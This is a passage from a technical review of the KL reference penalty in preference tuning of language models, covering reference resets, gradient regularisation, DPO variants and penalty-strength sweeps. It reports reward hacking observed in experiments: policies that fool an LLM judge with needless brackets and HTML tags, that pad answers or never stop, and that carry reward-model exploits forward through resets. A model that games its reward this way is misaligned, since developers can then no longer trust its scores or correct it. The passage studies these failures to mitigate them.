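Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where this leads if every round reaches its optimum. Call the supervised policy $\pi_0$. By the formula for the best penalised policy, the first round ends at $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. The second round starts from that policy and multiplies by the same factor again, so it ends at $\pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$. After $i$ rounds,

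$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{\,i r/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0\, e^{\,r/(\beta/i)},$$

which is also the optimum of a single round with a penalty strength of β/i.

In the earlier example, the supervised policy favours flattery over candour 90 to 1, while people prefer candour three to one. If the reference is reset to the newly tuned policy after each round, each round at β = 1 divides the odds of flattery by three, so the candid answer becomes more likely after five rounds. But if the reward model overrates a garbled answer by two points, each round also multiplies that answer's odds relative to the good one by about 7.4. If it starts at a million to one against, it overtakes the good answer after seven rounds. With enough resets, the original reference rules out only answers it gives zero probability.

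The match extends beyond the optimum. Substituting the formula for $\pi_{i-1}$ into the objective of round $i$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}) \;=\; i\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{\beta}{i}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\right) + \text{constant}.$$

The two objectives therefore rank all policies in the same order. If resets work better in practice than a weak fixed penalty, that must be because rounds stop before reaching their optimum or because the optimiser takes a different path.

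In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, a reset makes the tuned model the new prior, and the next round applies the reward to it as evidence. With an unchanged reward model, five rounds count the same human judgements five times. This suggests that a reset makes sense when the developer first collects new comparisons of the current model's answers, because each round then adds new evidence and replacing the prior follows Bayes' rule.

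### Resets against weaker penalties

Ackermann and colleagues found a large practical difference between resets and a weaker penalty. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels. They also used the gold model's scores for the final summaries as the true reward.

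They trained with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. They normally reset the reference every 200 steps, and they tuned β separately for runs with and without resets. The table shows how often the gold model rated each model's summaries above the dataset's own.

| Model | Supervised policy | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
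|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Under GRPO, resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models. Pythia 1B with resets even beat Pythia 2.8B without them. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which already had the highest win rate, gained nothing. The table doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

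For Pythia 1B, the researchers tried six fixed strengths between 0.03 and 0.08, and none matched the resets. By the formula, five rounds at β = 0.3 should have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two runs did score roughly the same on the reward model they were trained to maximise, but the run with resets scored much higher on the gold model.

They also tried keeping the supervised policy as the reference while lowering the penalty to β/i in round $i$. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. If every earlier round had converged, the two objectives would have differed only in scale, so the gap probably arose because some rounds didn't reach the theoretical optimum. A reset keeps the next round close to the policy that training actually found, whereas the schedule still penalizes distance from the supervised one.

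### Flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues think the policies at the end of a long round are better starting points because they lie at flatter optima. An optimum is flat if small changes to the model's parameters hardly lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. The researchers argue that a sharp optimum is often a mistake in the reward model. If two summaries are nearly the same, people should value them about equally, so a large difference between their scores is suspicious.

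Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between answers. Let $P$ be the probability that two of the policy's answers lie within a distance δ of each other while their scores differ by more than $K$, where $K$ is greater than $L\delta$. Then the reward model's average loss on comparisons of the policy's answers exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P.$$

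For example, if the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most 0.5, and 10% of all pairs are similar answers whose scores differ by more than 3, the excess loss is at least 0.02. This is modest compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing, though the actual excess may be larger.

Another part of the proof connecting flatness in the parameters to similar scores for similar answers is less secure for language models. It assumes that answers vary continuously, with bell-shaped noise around an average answer. But a language model chooses separate word pieces, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts.

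The researchers therefore checked the prediction on Pythia 1B. At the start of each round, the reward rose quickly and so did the *gradient norm*, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters. After the reward levelled off, the gradient norm shrank, the optimum became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next round then began with this improved reward model. This fits their finding that longer rounds generally worked better, although rounds of 400 steps took too much compute. The measurements show that flatness and accuracy change together, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed flatness alone would give.

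A penalty on the gradient norm comes closer to such an experiment. With *gradient regularisation*, training maximises

$$J(\pi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\nabla J$ is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which changes would make the slope gentler. In one maths experiment this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The method needs no reference model.

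On the summarisation task, strong gradient regularisation made the reward model more accurate on Qwen 2.5 0.5B's answers than at the start of training. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such improvement with a KL penalty or resets. Gradient regularisation also beat a KL penalty in their tests on chat instructions and school mathematics. But in single runs comparing versions of it on summarisation, the best result for Pythia 1B was 58.4%, below the 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets. Flatness therefore probably doesn't fully explain why resets worked so well there.

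Flatness also doesn't protect against every error. If a reward model overrates flattery in any wording, the optimum may be broad and flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour flat but incorrect optima, although they did not observe this.

### Resets in DPO, and losses without a reference

In DPO, resetting the reference to the current model returns every training pair to its initial weight of one half. This restarts corrections that had faded as the model's odds of producing the preferred answer over the rejected one moved away from the reference's. It also renews the weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, pushing the probabilities of those answers further apart.

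Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced resets for DPO under the name Trust Region DPO, or TR-DPO. Ackermann and colleagues describe its aim as countering DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers together. In the summarisation test, TR-DPO changed DPO's win rate by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets helped less here because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. Resets may also have helped less because DPO reuses the same recorded pairs after each one, while GRPO learns from answers the current model has just written.

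Restoring the fading weights had little effect on overall quality, which is some evidence that they aren't the main thing holding DPO back. However, a win rate doesn't measure whether a particular flaw became rarer.

Other methods leave the reference out of the preference loss. The best known is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024. It scores an answer by the model's average log-probability per word piece, and its loss is

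$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - m\right),$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in word pieces and $m$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Here β only scales the scores. The weight on a pair depends on how the model ranks it now, wherever the supervised policy started.

Suppose both answers have 100 word pieces, β is 2 and $m$ is 1. The weight on the pair correcting the flattery is 0.75 when the model favors the flattering answer 90 to 1 and 0.73 when the odds are even, so the correction barely fades. But the weight doesn't fall to one half until the candid answer leads by 50 nats, while a three-to-one preference justifies a lead of only about 1.1 nats. Without a reference penalty, developers have to limit this overshooting by other means, such as a low learning rate or a short training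 run.

### Long runs on problems with checkable answers

Resets have also become common in long training runs for reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with programs checking the answers. The researchers found that even with a penalty strength of only 0.0001, the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on and shrink the model's updates.

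When progress stalled or validation scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients. Simply extending the first run had caused a sharp drop on programming-contest problems, but the model kept improving when training continued after a reset. The final model scored 14.7 points higher than the starting model on mathematics and 13.9 points higher on coding. The researchers always reset the reference and the optimiser together, and they changed the data and other settings between some runs, so we can't tell how much the new reference contributed to these gains.

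Ackermann and colleagues doubt that a dominant KL term explains the benefit of resets, since a smaller β would then work just as well. Their summarisation results support this view, but those runs used a learned reward model. When a program can check the answers, there may be fewer bad answers that score highly, and the size of the KL term may matter more.

Unlike a fixed reference, a frequently updated one limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually move. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used one while rewarding models for shorter reasoning. Under such a reward, a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. On school mathematics, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave answers 22% shorter than in a run without the reward, with the same accuracy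 of 91%. Both runs used the same kind of moving reference, so the comparison shows the effect of the reward but gives little evidence about the reference.

The most recent possible reference is the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tests this reference on models trained from scratch, which have no supervised policy to refer to. When the reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, GRPO without the penalty collapsed, making more errors as training went on. So a developer may have good reason to limit each update even when there is no earlier model worth staying close to.

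### Which developers keep the penalty

A program that checks mathematical answers is as accurate on rare answers as on common ones. The coverage argument for a reference penalty is therefore much weaker here than with a learned reward model, and several developers have dropped the penalty for such tasks. Zhipu AI left it out of the reasoning stage in *GLM-4.5* (2025). Xiaomi did the same in *MiMo* (2025) and reported no loss of stability. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports that this allowed freer updates without causing over-optimisation or instability.

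DeepSeek used a weak penalty and regularly reset the reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. One of the models, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds of 400. If every round had converged, the result would match that of a single round with a coefficient of about 0.00004.

R1-Zero also had no supervised stage, because DeepSeek suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand example answers before reinforcement learning.

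When reinforcement learning levels off in its agent training, Zhipu AI trains a new supervised model on the improved model's answers and resumes reinforcement learning from that new model. This changes the starting point of the next round, whereas an ordinary reset changes only the reference.

Accounts conflict on whether Moonshot AI's Kimi models use a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that keep one for stability. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Both could be right if Ackermann and colleagues mean a penalty measured against the policy that generated the latest answers.

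According to Lambert, Zhipu AI also removed the penalty from GLM-5 to speed up improvement. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert's group found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final training method. Lambert argues that the main danger in training such agents is now a mismatch between the policy being updated and the one that generated the data. It grows when an agent takes many steps or when the software that generates answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Several developers now skip updates on word pieces where the two policies disagree too much.

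These choices are not always judgements about safety or quality. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because a second model wouldn't fit in the memory of its two processors. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compared training methods and concluded that the penalty wasn't critical, but still used it to train the final model.

Checkable answers don't prevent every failure. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with no penalty and grouped the problems by difficulty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group and rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy improved on both. The researchers regard the neglect of hard problems as a kind of reward hacking, although the changes are small and the reward correctly identified right answers throughout.

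Developers' experience with mathematics and code also doesn't show that a chatbot trained on human preferences would be safe without a penalty, because a learned reward model can still overrate unfamiliar answers.

### Carrying an exploit forward

Resetting the reference to the current model makes everything that model has learned part of the new reference, including any exploits. Suppose the supervised policy gives a garbled answer once for every million good ones, and the reward model overrates the garbled answer by two points. At β = 0.3, each round of training to convergence multiplies the odds of the garbled answer by about 790. If these are the only two answers, the model gives the garbled one 38% of the time after two rounds with a reset between them.

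Suppose the developer discovers the error and corrects the reward model so that both answers get the same score. The optimum would return to one garbled answer per million good ones if the reference were the supervised policy. With the reference from the second reset, the garbled answer would stay at 38%, and the developer would have to penalise it or restore an older reference.

Such compounding did not dominate Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, where the reward model became more accurate within each round and the gold scores improved. On chat instructions, however, resets did slightly worse than a fixed penalty in two of three repetitions of the whole procedure, and better only in the one with the most accurate reward model. One would expect this if resets built on the reward model's mistakes as well as its correct judgements, but three repetitions are too few to establish it.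 A more direct test would plant a known exploit and compare how it spreads with and without resets.

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this objection by moving the model back instead of moving the reference forward. It keeps a running average of the model's parameters during training. At regular intervals it replaces the model with that average, then starts a new average from the initial model.

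Developers who use resets have had to control exploits by other means. During NVIDIA's third run, the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the researchers penalised unfinished answers in the reward. DeepSeek saw the score from its helpfulness reward model rise while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage.

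## What experiments that vary the penalty's strength show

The most direct test of the reference penalty is to train the same model several times, changing only β, and compare the true reward. Having people judge thousands of answers from every run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model instead, as in the summarisation tests of reference resets. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then tuned a supervised GPT-3 model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

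### Early stopping or a better curve

As the tuned model moved away from the supervised one, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the supervised model, the gain in gold score roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

except very close to the start. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

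Gao and colleagues repeated the tuning with several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the supervised model, but at any given distance from that model, the gold score was the same as in a run without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as *early stopping*, which means ending an unpenalised run once it reaches the same distance.

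Changing the penalty's strength moves the model along the curve but doesn't raise the curve. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 7.4 nats. A penalty that holds the model at 7.4 nats reaches that peak, and one that holds it at 1 nat gives a gain of 1, but no penalty strength gives more than 1.36. A better reward model can raise the peak. If $b$ falls to 0.4, the gain at 7.4 nats rises to 1.63, and the new peak is 1.79 at about 20 nats. Larger proxy models had roughly this effect in the experiments. As the proxy's size increased, $a$ hardly changed, while $b$ changed smoothly and the gold scores improved. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped.

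At a given distance from the supervised model, models trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores. This is expected in theory, because the best penalised policy is the one that gets the most proxy reward for its distance. But the gold score stayed the same in these runs, so the higher proxy score only widened the gap between the two. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

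Gao and colleagues also warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings. One reason for caution is that their algorithm, PPO, already discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the model. Even in runs with no reference penalty, the distance from the supervised model therefore grew much more slowly than it would have without PPO's restraint. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

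Distance is also a crude measure of what training has changed. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves a policy only about 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for a similar improvement. Some changes add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour considerably. Removing flattery from a model that flatters in half its answers takes only 0.7 nats, but the model could move ten times as far and still flatter just as often. A curve of average reward against distance would not distinguish these two cases.

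### When the penalty adds something to early stopping

If the penalty only does what early stopping does, it should add little to a run that already stops early. Ackermann and colleagues ran a relevant comparison on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for chat assistants. GPT-4.1 nano chose between pairs of answers to create the reward model's training data, and later judged the tuned models' answers against reference answers. The researchers stopped every run early based on its win rate during training.

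| Model | Supervised policy | Tuned, no penalty | Tuned, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points even though runs with and without it both stopped early. On this task, it seems to have produced better models than an unpenalised run did at any point. The result may differ from the 2022 one because of the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers and had no separate constraint keeping the model close to a recent policy, so their unpenalised runs were less constrained than those with PPO.

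The comparison is somewhat biased towards the penalty, because the researchers tried between two and five penalty strengths for each model and kept the best. The results also vary, with two repetitions of the whole procedure for the 1.5B model, using new supervised and reward models, giving penalised win rates of 25.1% and 38.5%. The researchers give no distances for these runs, so we can't tell whether the penalised models were better at the same distance or had stopped at a better one.

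### Reliable and unreliable feedback

Ackermann and colleagues also varied the quality of the feedback. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program graded each response by comparing its final answer with the correct one. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored correctness from 1 to 5, using the problem, the correct answer and the trained model's reasoning. The table gives the accuracy on test problems.

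| Feedback | Model | Before training | No penalty | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program as judge, the smaller model scored about 8 points lower with the penalty than without it, while the larger model scored almost the same either way. With the language model as judge, the larger model fell far below its original accuracy without a penalty but improved by 18 points with one. The researchers saw a model trained without the penalty learn to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags.

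The coverage argument predicts this, since only the fallible judge is likely to overrate strange answers. The effect has the same direction in both model sizes but differs in magnitude. The two most striking results, the loss of 8 points and the rise from 1.9% to 55.5%, come from different models. The smaller model's gain of 3.5 points under the judge is within the noise, since the standard deviation over three runs was 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. The researchers report no spread for the larger model.

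The experiment tests only two penalty strengths, β = 0.05 and zero. Ackermann and colleagues took the value 0.05 from their other work without tuning it, and they tried two learning rates without the penalty but apparently only one with it. A weaker penalty might have prevented the collapse while doing less harm to the smaller model's results under the program.

The 8-point loss more likely came from the penalty slowing training than from the reference locking in wrong answers, and a longer run would probably have closed some of the gap. A correct answer earned up to two points of reward. By the odds formula, the best policy at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by $e^{2/0.05}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. A penalty that weak hardly prevents any correct answer that the model has a realistic chance of giving.

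Timing also matters in the judged runs. Without a penalty, the smaller model's true accuracy peaked quite early and then fell while the judge's score kept rising, so stopping at the peak would have meant much less damage. But a developer would have needed a reliable measure of accuracy to know when to stop, and could also have used that measure as the reward.

The penalty didn't make up for the poor judge. With both, the larger model was 55.5% accurate, 17 points lower than with the same penalty and the program in place of the judge. Better feedback also limited the damage. With a stronger judge of 4 billion parameters, the smaller model did about as well without any penalty as it had with the weak judge and gradient regularisation, when it reached 41.0%.

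The program's feedback was also imperfect. Its formatting bonuses added up to three points, more than the two for a correct answer, and without regularisation the smaller model focused too much on formatting. The comparison is therefore between mildly and severely flawed feedback.

### Removing only the tie to the starting model

A run with β = 0 may lose two kinds of restraint at once, one on the total distance from the supervised model and one on the size of each step. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, separate them. Their objective subtracts the penalty

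$$\beta\Big[\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of preference tuning, $\pi_t$ is the current model, and α divides the penalty between them. If $A$ is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the average for its prompt, the best policy for one round is

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_0^{\alpha}\, \pi_t^{1-\alpha}\, e^{A/\beta}.$$

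Repeated rounds settle where $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$, which gives $\pi \propto \pi_0\, e^{A/(\alpha\beta)}$, the optimum for an ordinary reference penalty of strength αβ. At α = 0 there is no such fixed point, because each round again multiplies the odds of a high-scoring answer, as happens when the reference is reset after every round.

He and colleagues fixed β, which limits each step, at 0.05 and lowered α in stages on a task that rewarded helpful answers. The scores improved and the answers grew longer. At α = 0 the answers were needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends an answer, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. The limit on each step hadn't weakened, but slow changes had accumulated in a direction that the feedback rewarded.

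A weak tie to the starting model seems to have been enough to prevent this. When the researchers varied β instead, holding α at 0.1, they found the method worked well over a range of values. At β = 0.05, the long-run penalty strength is only 0.005. But the experiment covers one task and one symptom. Some of the improvement at low α may also come from a judge favoring longer answers, in which case the problem began before α reached zero.

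He and colleagues go further and argue that dividing the penalty between two references gives a higher reward at a given distance. Their main plots are weak evidence for this. The horizontal axis shows the weighted sum of the two divergences for their own method, but the divergence from the starting model for the others. With α = 0.1, a model that was 20 nats from the starting model but had hardly changed in the latest round would appear at about 2 nats. The vertical axis shows scores from the same language model that supplied the training reward, and the 2022 experiments found that a higher proxy score at a given distance can be worthless. Separate win rates are better evidence that the method produces good models. Averaged over three tasks, GPT-4 Turbo picked the method's answers over the starting model's 92% of the time, compared with 85% for GRPO's.

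### Counting confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted high-confidence errors, which they define as wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 95% under the model. These errors are dangerous because a system that sends only doubtful answers to a human for review will let them through.

Five pretrained models each made 38 to 104 confident errors on 22,267 factual questions. Their instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. Those versions had been through both imitation and preference tuning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

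To test β, the researchers started from an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and also used it as the reference. They ran DPO for one pass through 3,000 preference pairs.

| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| DPO, β = 0.20 | 1,595 | 47.4% |
| DPO, β = 0.10 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% |

The weaker the tie to the reference, the more often the model was confidently wrong and the less accurate it became. The increase from 1,595 to 1,701 confident errors is small, about half a percentage point of all questions, but it is probably not just noise. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues report 1,641 errors for what seems to be the same set-up at β = 0.10, so repeating a run may change the count by roughly 10. However, two runs are too few to measure that variation well.

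The penalty limited the harm that preference tuning did, as its defenders would expect. Its critics can point out that it also left the flaw almost unchanged, since the reference model already made 1,615 confident errors and the strictest setting removed only 20 of them. But this isn't evidence of lock-in, because loosening the penalty increased the errors. If the penalty had been holding back a correction, loosening it would have reduced them. The preference pairs came from a general collection of judgements about answer quality and evidently did not discourage confident errors. Huang and colleagues suspect that human preferences reward assertive answers. Testing whether the penalty locks in this flaw would require feedback that marks down confident errors.

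Training length had a far larger effect than β. At β = 0.10, the number of confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 1,890 after three and 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell by almost four points. After ten passes the count was down to 2,137, but accuracy had fallen further. With the same β and training length, replacing the preference data with an Anthropic dataset raised the count from 1,630 to 1,718, almost as much as cutting β to a quarter of its value.

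Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which rewards a wider margin between the preferred and the rejected answer however wide it already is. They therefore cap the margin. Once a pair reaches the cap it no longer affects training, which amounts to early stopping for each pair separately. The cap is lower for prompts where the reference model is uncertain. With this change the count stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three values of β, and after eight passes it was 1,559. Since β made almost no difference once the margin was capped, the results suggest that it had mattered mainly by determining how far training pushed pairs the model had already learned.

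SimPO, whose loss has no reference model, produced 1,687 confident errors and 45.4% accuracy after one pass over the same amount of data. These results are slightly worse than ordinary DPO's, but SimPO also corrects for length and uses a fixed margin, so the missing reference may not be the cause.

### Does strict tuning make later exploitation worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to count against the penalty. They first tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at β = 0.31, 1 and 2.38, then trained each of the three resulting models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. The training reward was the average score of three small reward models, and exact-answer accuracy served as the true reward.

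To measure exploitation, Sahoo and colleagues divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They summed the positive values of this difference, which they called the Goodhart gap, over training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing β. They conclude that stricter tuning in the first stage leads to more exploitation in the second. They argue that a strict penalty makes the model's answers less varied, and that the second stage then pushes those answers into the reward models' blind spots.

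Three runs are very little evidence for this. Even if β had no effect, three totals would come out in increasing order one time in six. The paper reports the perfect rank correlation as statistically significant, but with three runs it cannot be. β also multiplied the penalty in the second stage. At the same distance from the starting point, the penalty on the strictest model was almost eight times as strong as on the loosest. Any difference between them could have come from either stage or both.

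The measurements don't support the explanation either. After the first stage, the entropy of the three models' predictions, which measures how varied they are, was almost the same, at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's theory predicts that entropy falls as β rises, but the derivation in its appendix has entropy rising with β. The derivation is more plausible, because lowering β lets the model move further from the reference and concentrate on high-scoring answers. The stricter models' answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, which should have made exploitation harder.

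The measure of exploitation also has a problem. The gap was negative for most of training, which means accuracy had usually grown more than the proxy reward, relative to their starting values. In the run with the smallest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million. Dividing by a starting value close to zero would explain this. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so if that run's first measured accuracy was zero, a later accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. The gap could then be positive only when the model got every test problem wrong, and the run's low total would come from the scaling, whatever the model did to its reward.

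Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of β on one family of models, and that their fitted curve has three free parameters and so passes through all three points by construction. They still use the curve to recommend keeping β below about 1.08. Their question is worth asking because many developers follow DPO with reinforcement learning. Answering it would take repeated runs with the same second-stage penalty for every model, and a comparison of plain accuracies.

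### What a sweep over β can hide

Three of these studies use β = 0.05, but the same value can be a loose penalty in one study and a strict one in another because the rewards are scaled differently. Ackermann and colleagues applied it to mathematics rewards that could add up to five points, while He and colleagues first rescaled the rewards in every batch to a standard deviation of one. The DPO runs of Huang and colleagues had no separate reward, so β itself set the scale of the model's implicit reward.

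The effect of the penalty's strength can be confused with the effect of training length. In DPO, the weight on a pair depends on β times the distance its odds have moved. At β = 3, the weight falls below 0.05 once the odds have moved by about 1 nat. At β = 0.5, this takes about 6 nats. If both runs last equally long, the first may have nearly finished while the second is still changing, so comparing them partly measures how complete each run was. Stopping each run when it seems to have converged avoids this, but then the runs differ in length, and the experiments with χPO showed that extra passes through the data can make DPO much worse even at a fixed β.

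In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) trained a small network, rather than a language model, to choose which passages of an insurer's rules to consult before deciding whether a medical procedure is covered. One of their methods, IQL, imitates recorded actions but weights each one by $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is how much better than expected the action was. Here β works the other way round, so a larger value loosens the tie to the behaviour policy. They report that the method's published default settings, with β = 3 and 200 rounds of training, did worse than their own, with β = 10 and 1,000 rounds. They had also raised a third setting, which makes the estimates of future reward more optimistic, so the improvement might have come from any of the three changes or a combination. To separate just the effects of β and training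 length, they would have had to train with each β for both 200 and 1,000 rounds.

Sharifullin and colleagues also used DPO, with an imitating network as the reference. They tried β = 0.5, 1 and 3, and chose 3 with 2,000 rounds of training. Unless the runs at 0.5 and 1 were also trained for the length that suited each best, this choice is not evidence that staying close to the imitating network helps.

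A sweep is much more informative if it includes the distance each run reached, because the true reward of different runs can then be compared at the same distance. If the rewards match, as they did in 2022, the penalty only determines where training stops; otherwise, it also affects what the model learns on the way. Distance has to be measured the same way for every method. Ideally, the comparison covers each whole run, because two end points at different distances are compatible with either explanation.

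The results of a sweep also depend on the range of β it covers. In the earlier example, the supervised policy favours flattery 90 to 1, while people prefer candour three to one. If trained to the optimum, the model would practically never flatter at β = 0.05, but would do so 0.15% of the time at 0.1, 27% at 0.2 and 91% at 0.5. A sweep from 0.05 to 0.1 would therefore suggest that the penalty does nothing to preserve the flaw, and one from 0.5 upwards would suggest that it preserves nearly all of it.

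No sweep described here tracked a specific flaw that the feedback opposed. The AlpacaFarm runs measured general quality, the GSM8K runs measured accuracy, and the count of confident errors tracked a specific flaw but used feedback that did not oppose it. General quality is a poor substitute for counting a flaw because it can fall while the flaw becomes rarer, much as it fell in Chen and colleagues' experiment when models corrected more wrongly ranked pairs. A test of lock-in would first count a flaw in the supervised model's answers and check that the feedback rates answers with the flaw lower. It would then count the flaw again at each β, along with a known exploit of the reward model, to show both the benefit and the harm of loosening the penalty.

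## Is it the penalty or the starting point that keeps a flaw?

The supervised policy is usually both the reference and the model that preference tuning starts from. If a flaw outlasts tuning, the penalty may have held the model close to the reference, training may have ended before the model moved far, or the feedback may never have opposed the flaw. Lowering β helps only if the penalty is the cause, and it makes the flaw worse if the feedback rewards it.

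### Four causes and what each predicts

| Why the flaw survives | Effect of removing the penalty | What would reduce the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty outweighs feedback against the flaw | The flaw becomes rarer | A smaller β, or a reference without the flaw |
| Training starts at the supervised policy and moves too little | Little change over the same number of steps | Longer training or a different starting model |
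| The feedback never compares the flawed answer with a better one | No predictable change | New comparisons |
| The feedback approves of the flaw | The flaw becomes more common | Better feedback |

If the feedback always favours candour, the best policy without a penalty never flatters, but training still has to reach it from a supervised policy that flatters 90 to 1. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers to the same prompt. At the start, every answer flatters in 92% of groups of eight, and the model learns nothing about candour from those groups. With groups of 64, the figure is 49%. If the odds against a candid answer start at a million to one, a group of 64 contains one about once in 16,000 prompts. A short run would leave that flaw almost untouched, even with correct feedback and β at zero.

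One can tell slow training from a strong penalty by comparing the tuned model with the best policy for its β. If the model is still far from that policy, it stopped for some reason other than having reached the penalty's optimum. Chen and colleagues' estimates suggest this is true of most of the ranking errors that DPO leaves behind. Gao and colleagues also saw PPO's limit on each update slow a model's drift when there was no reference penalty.

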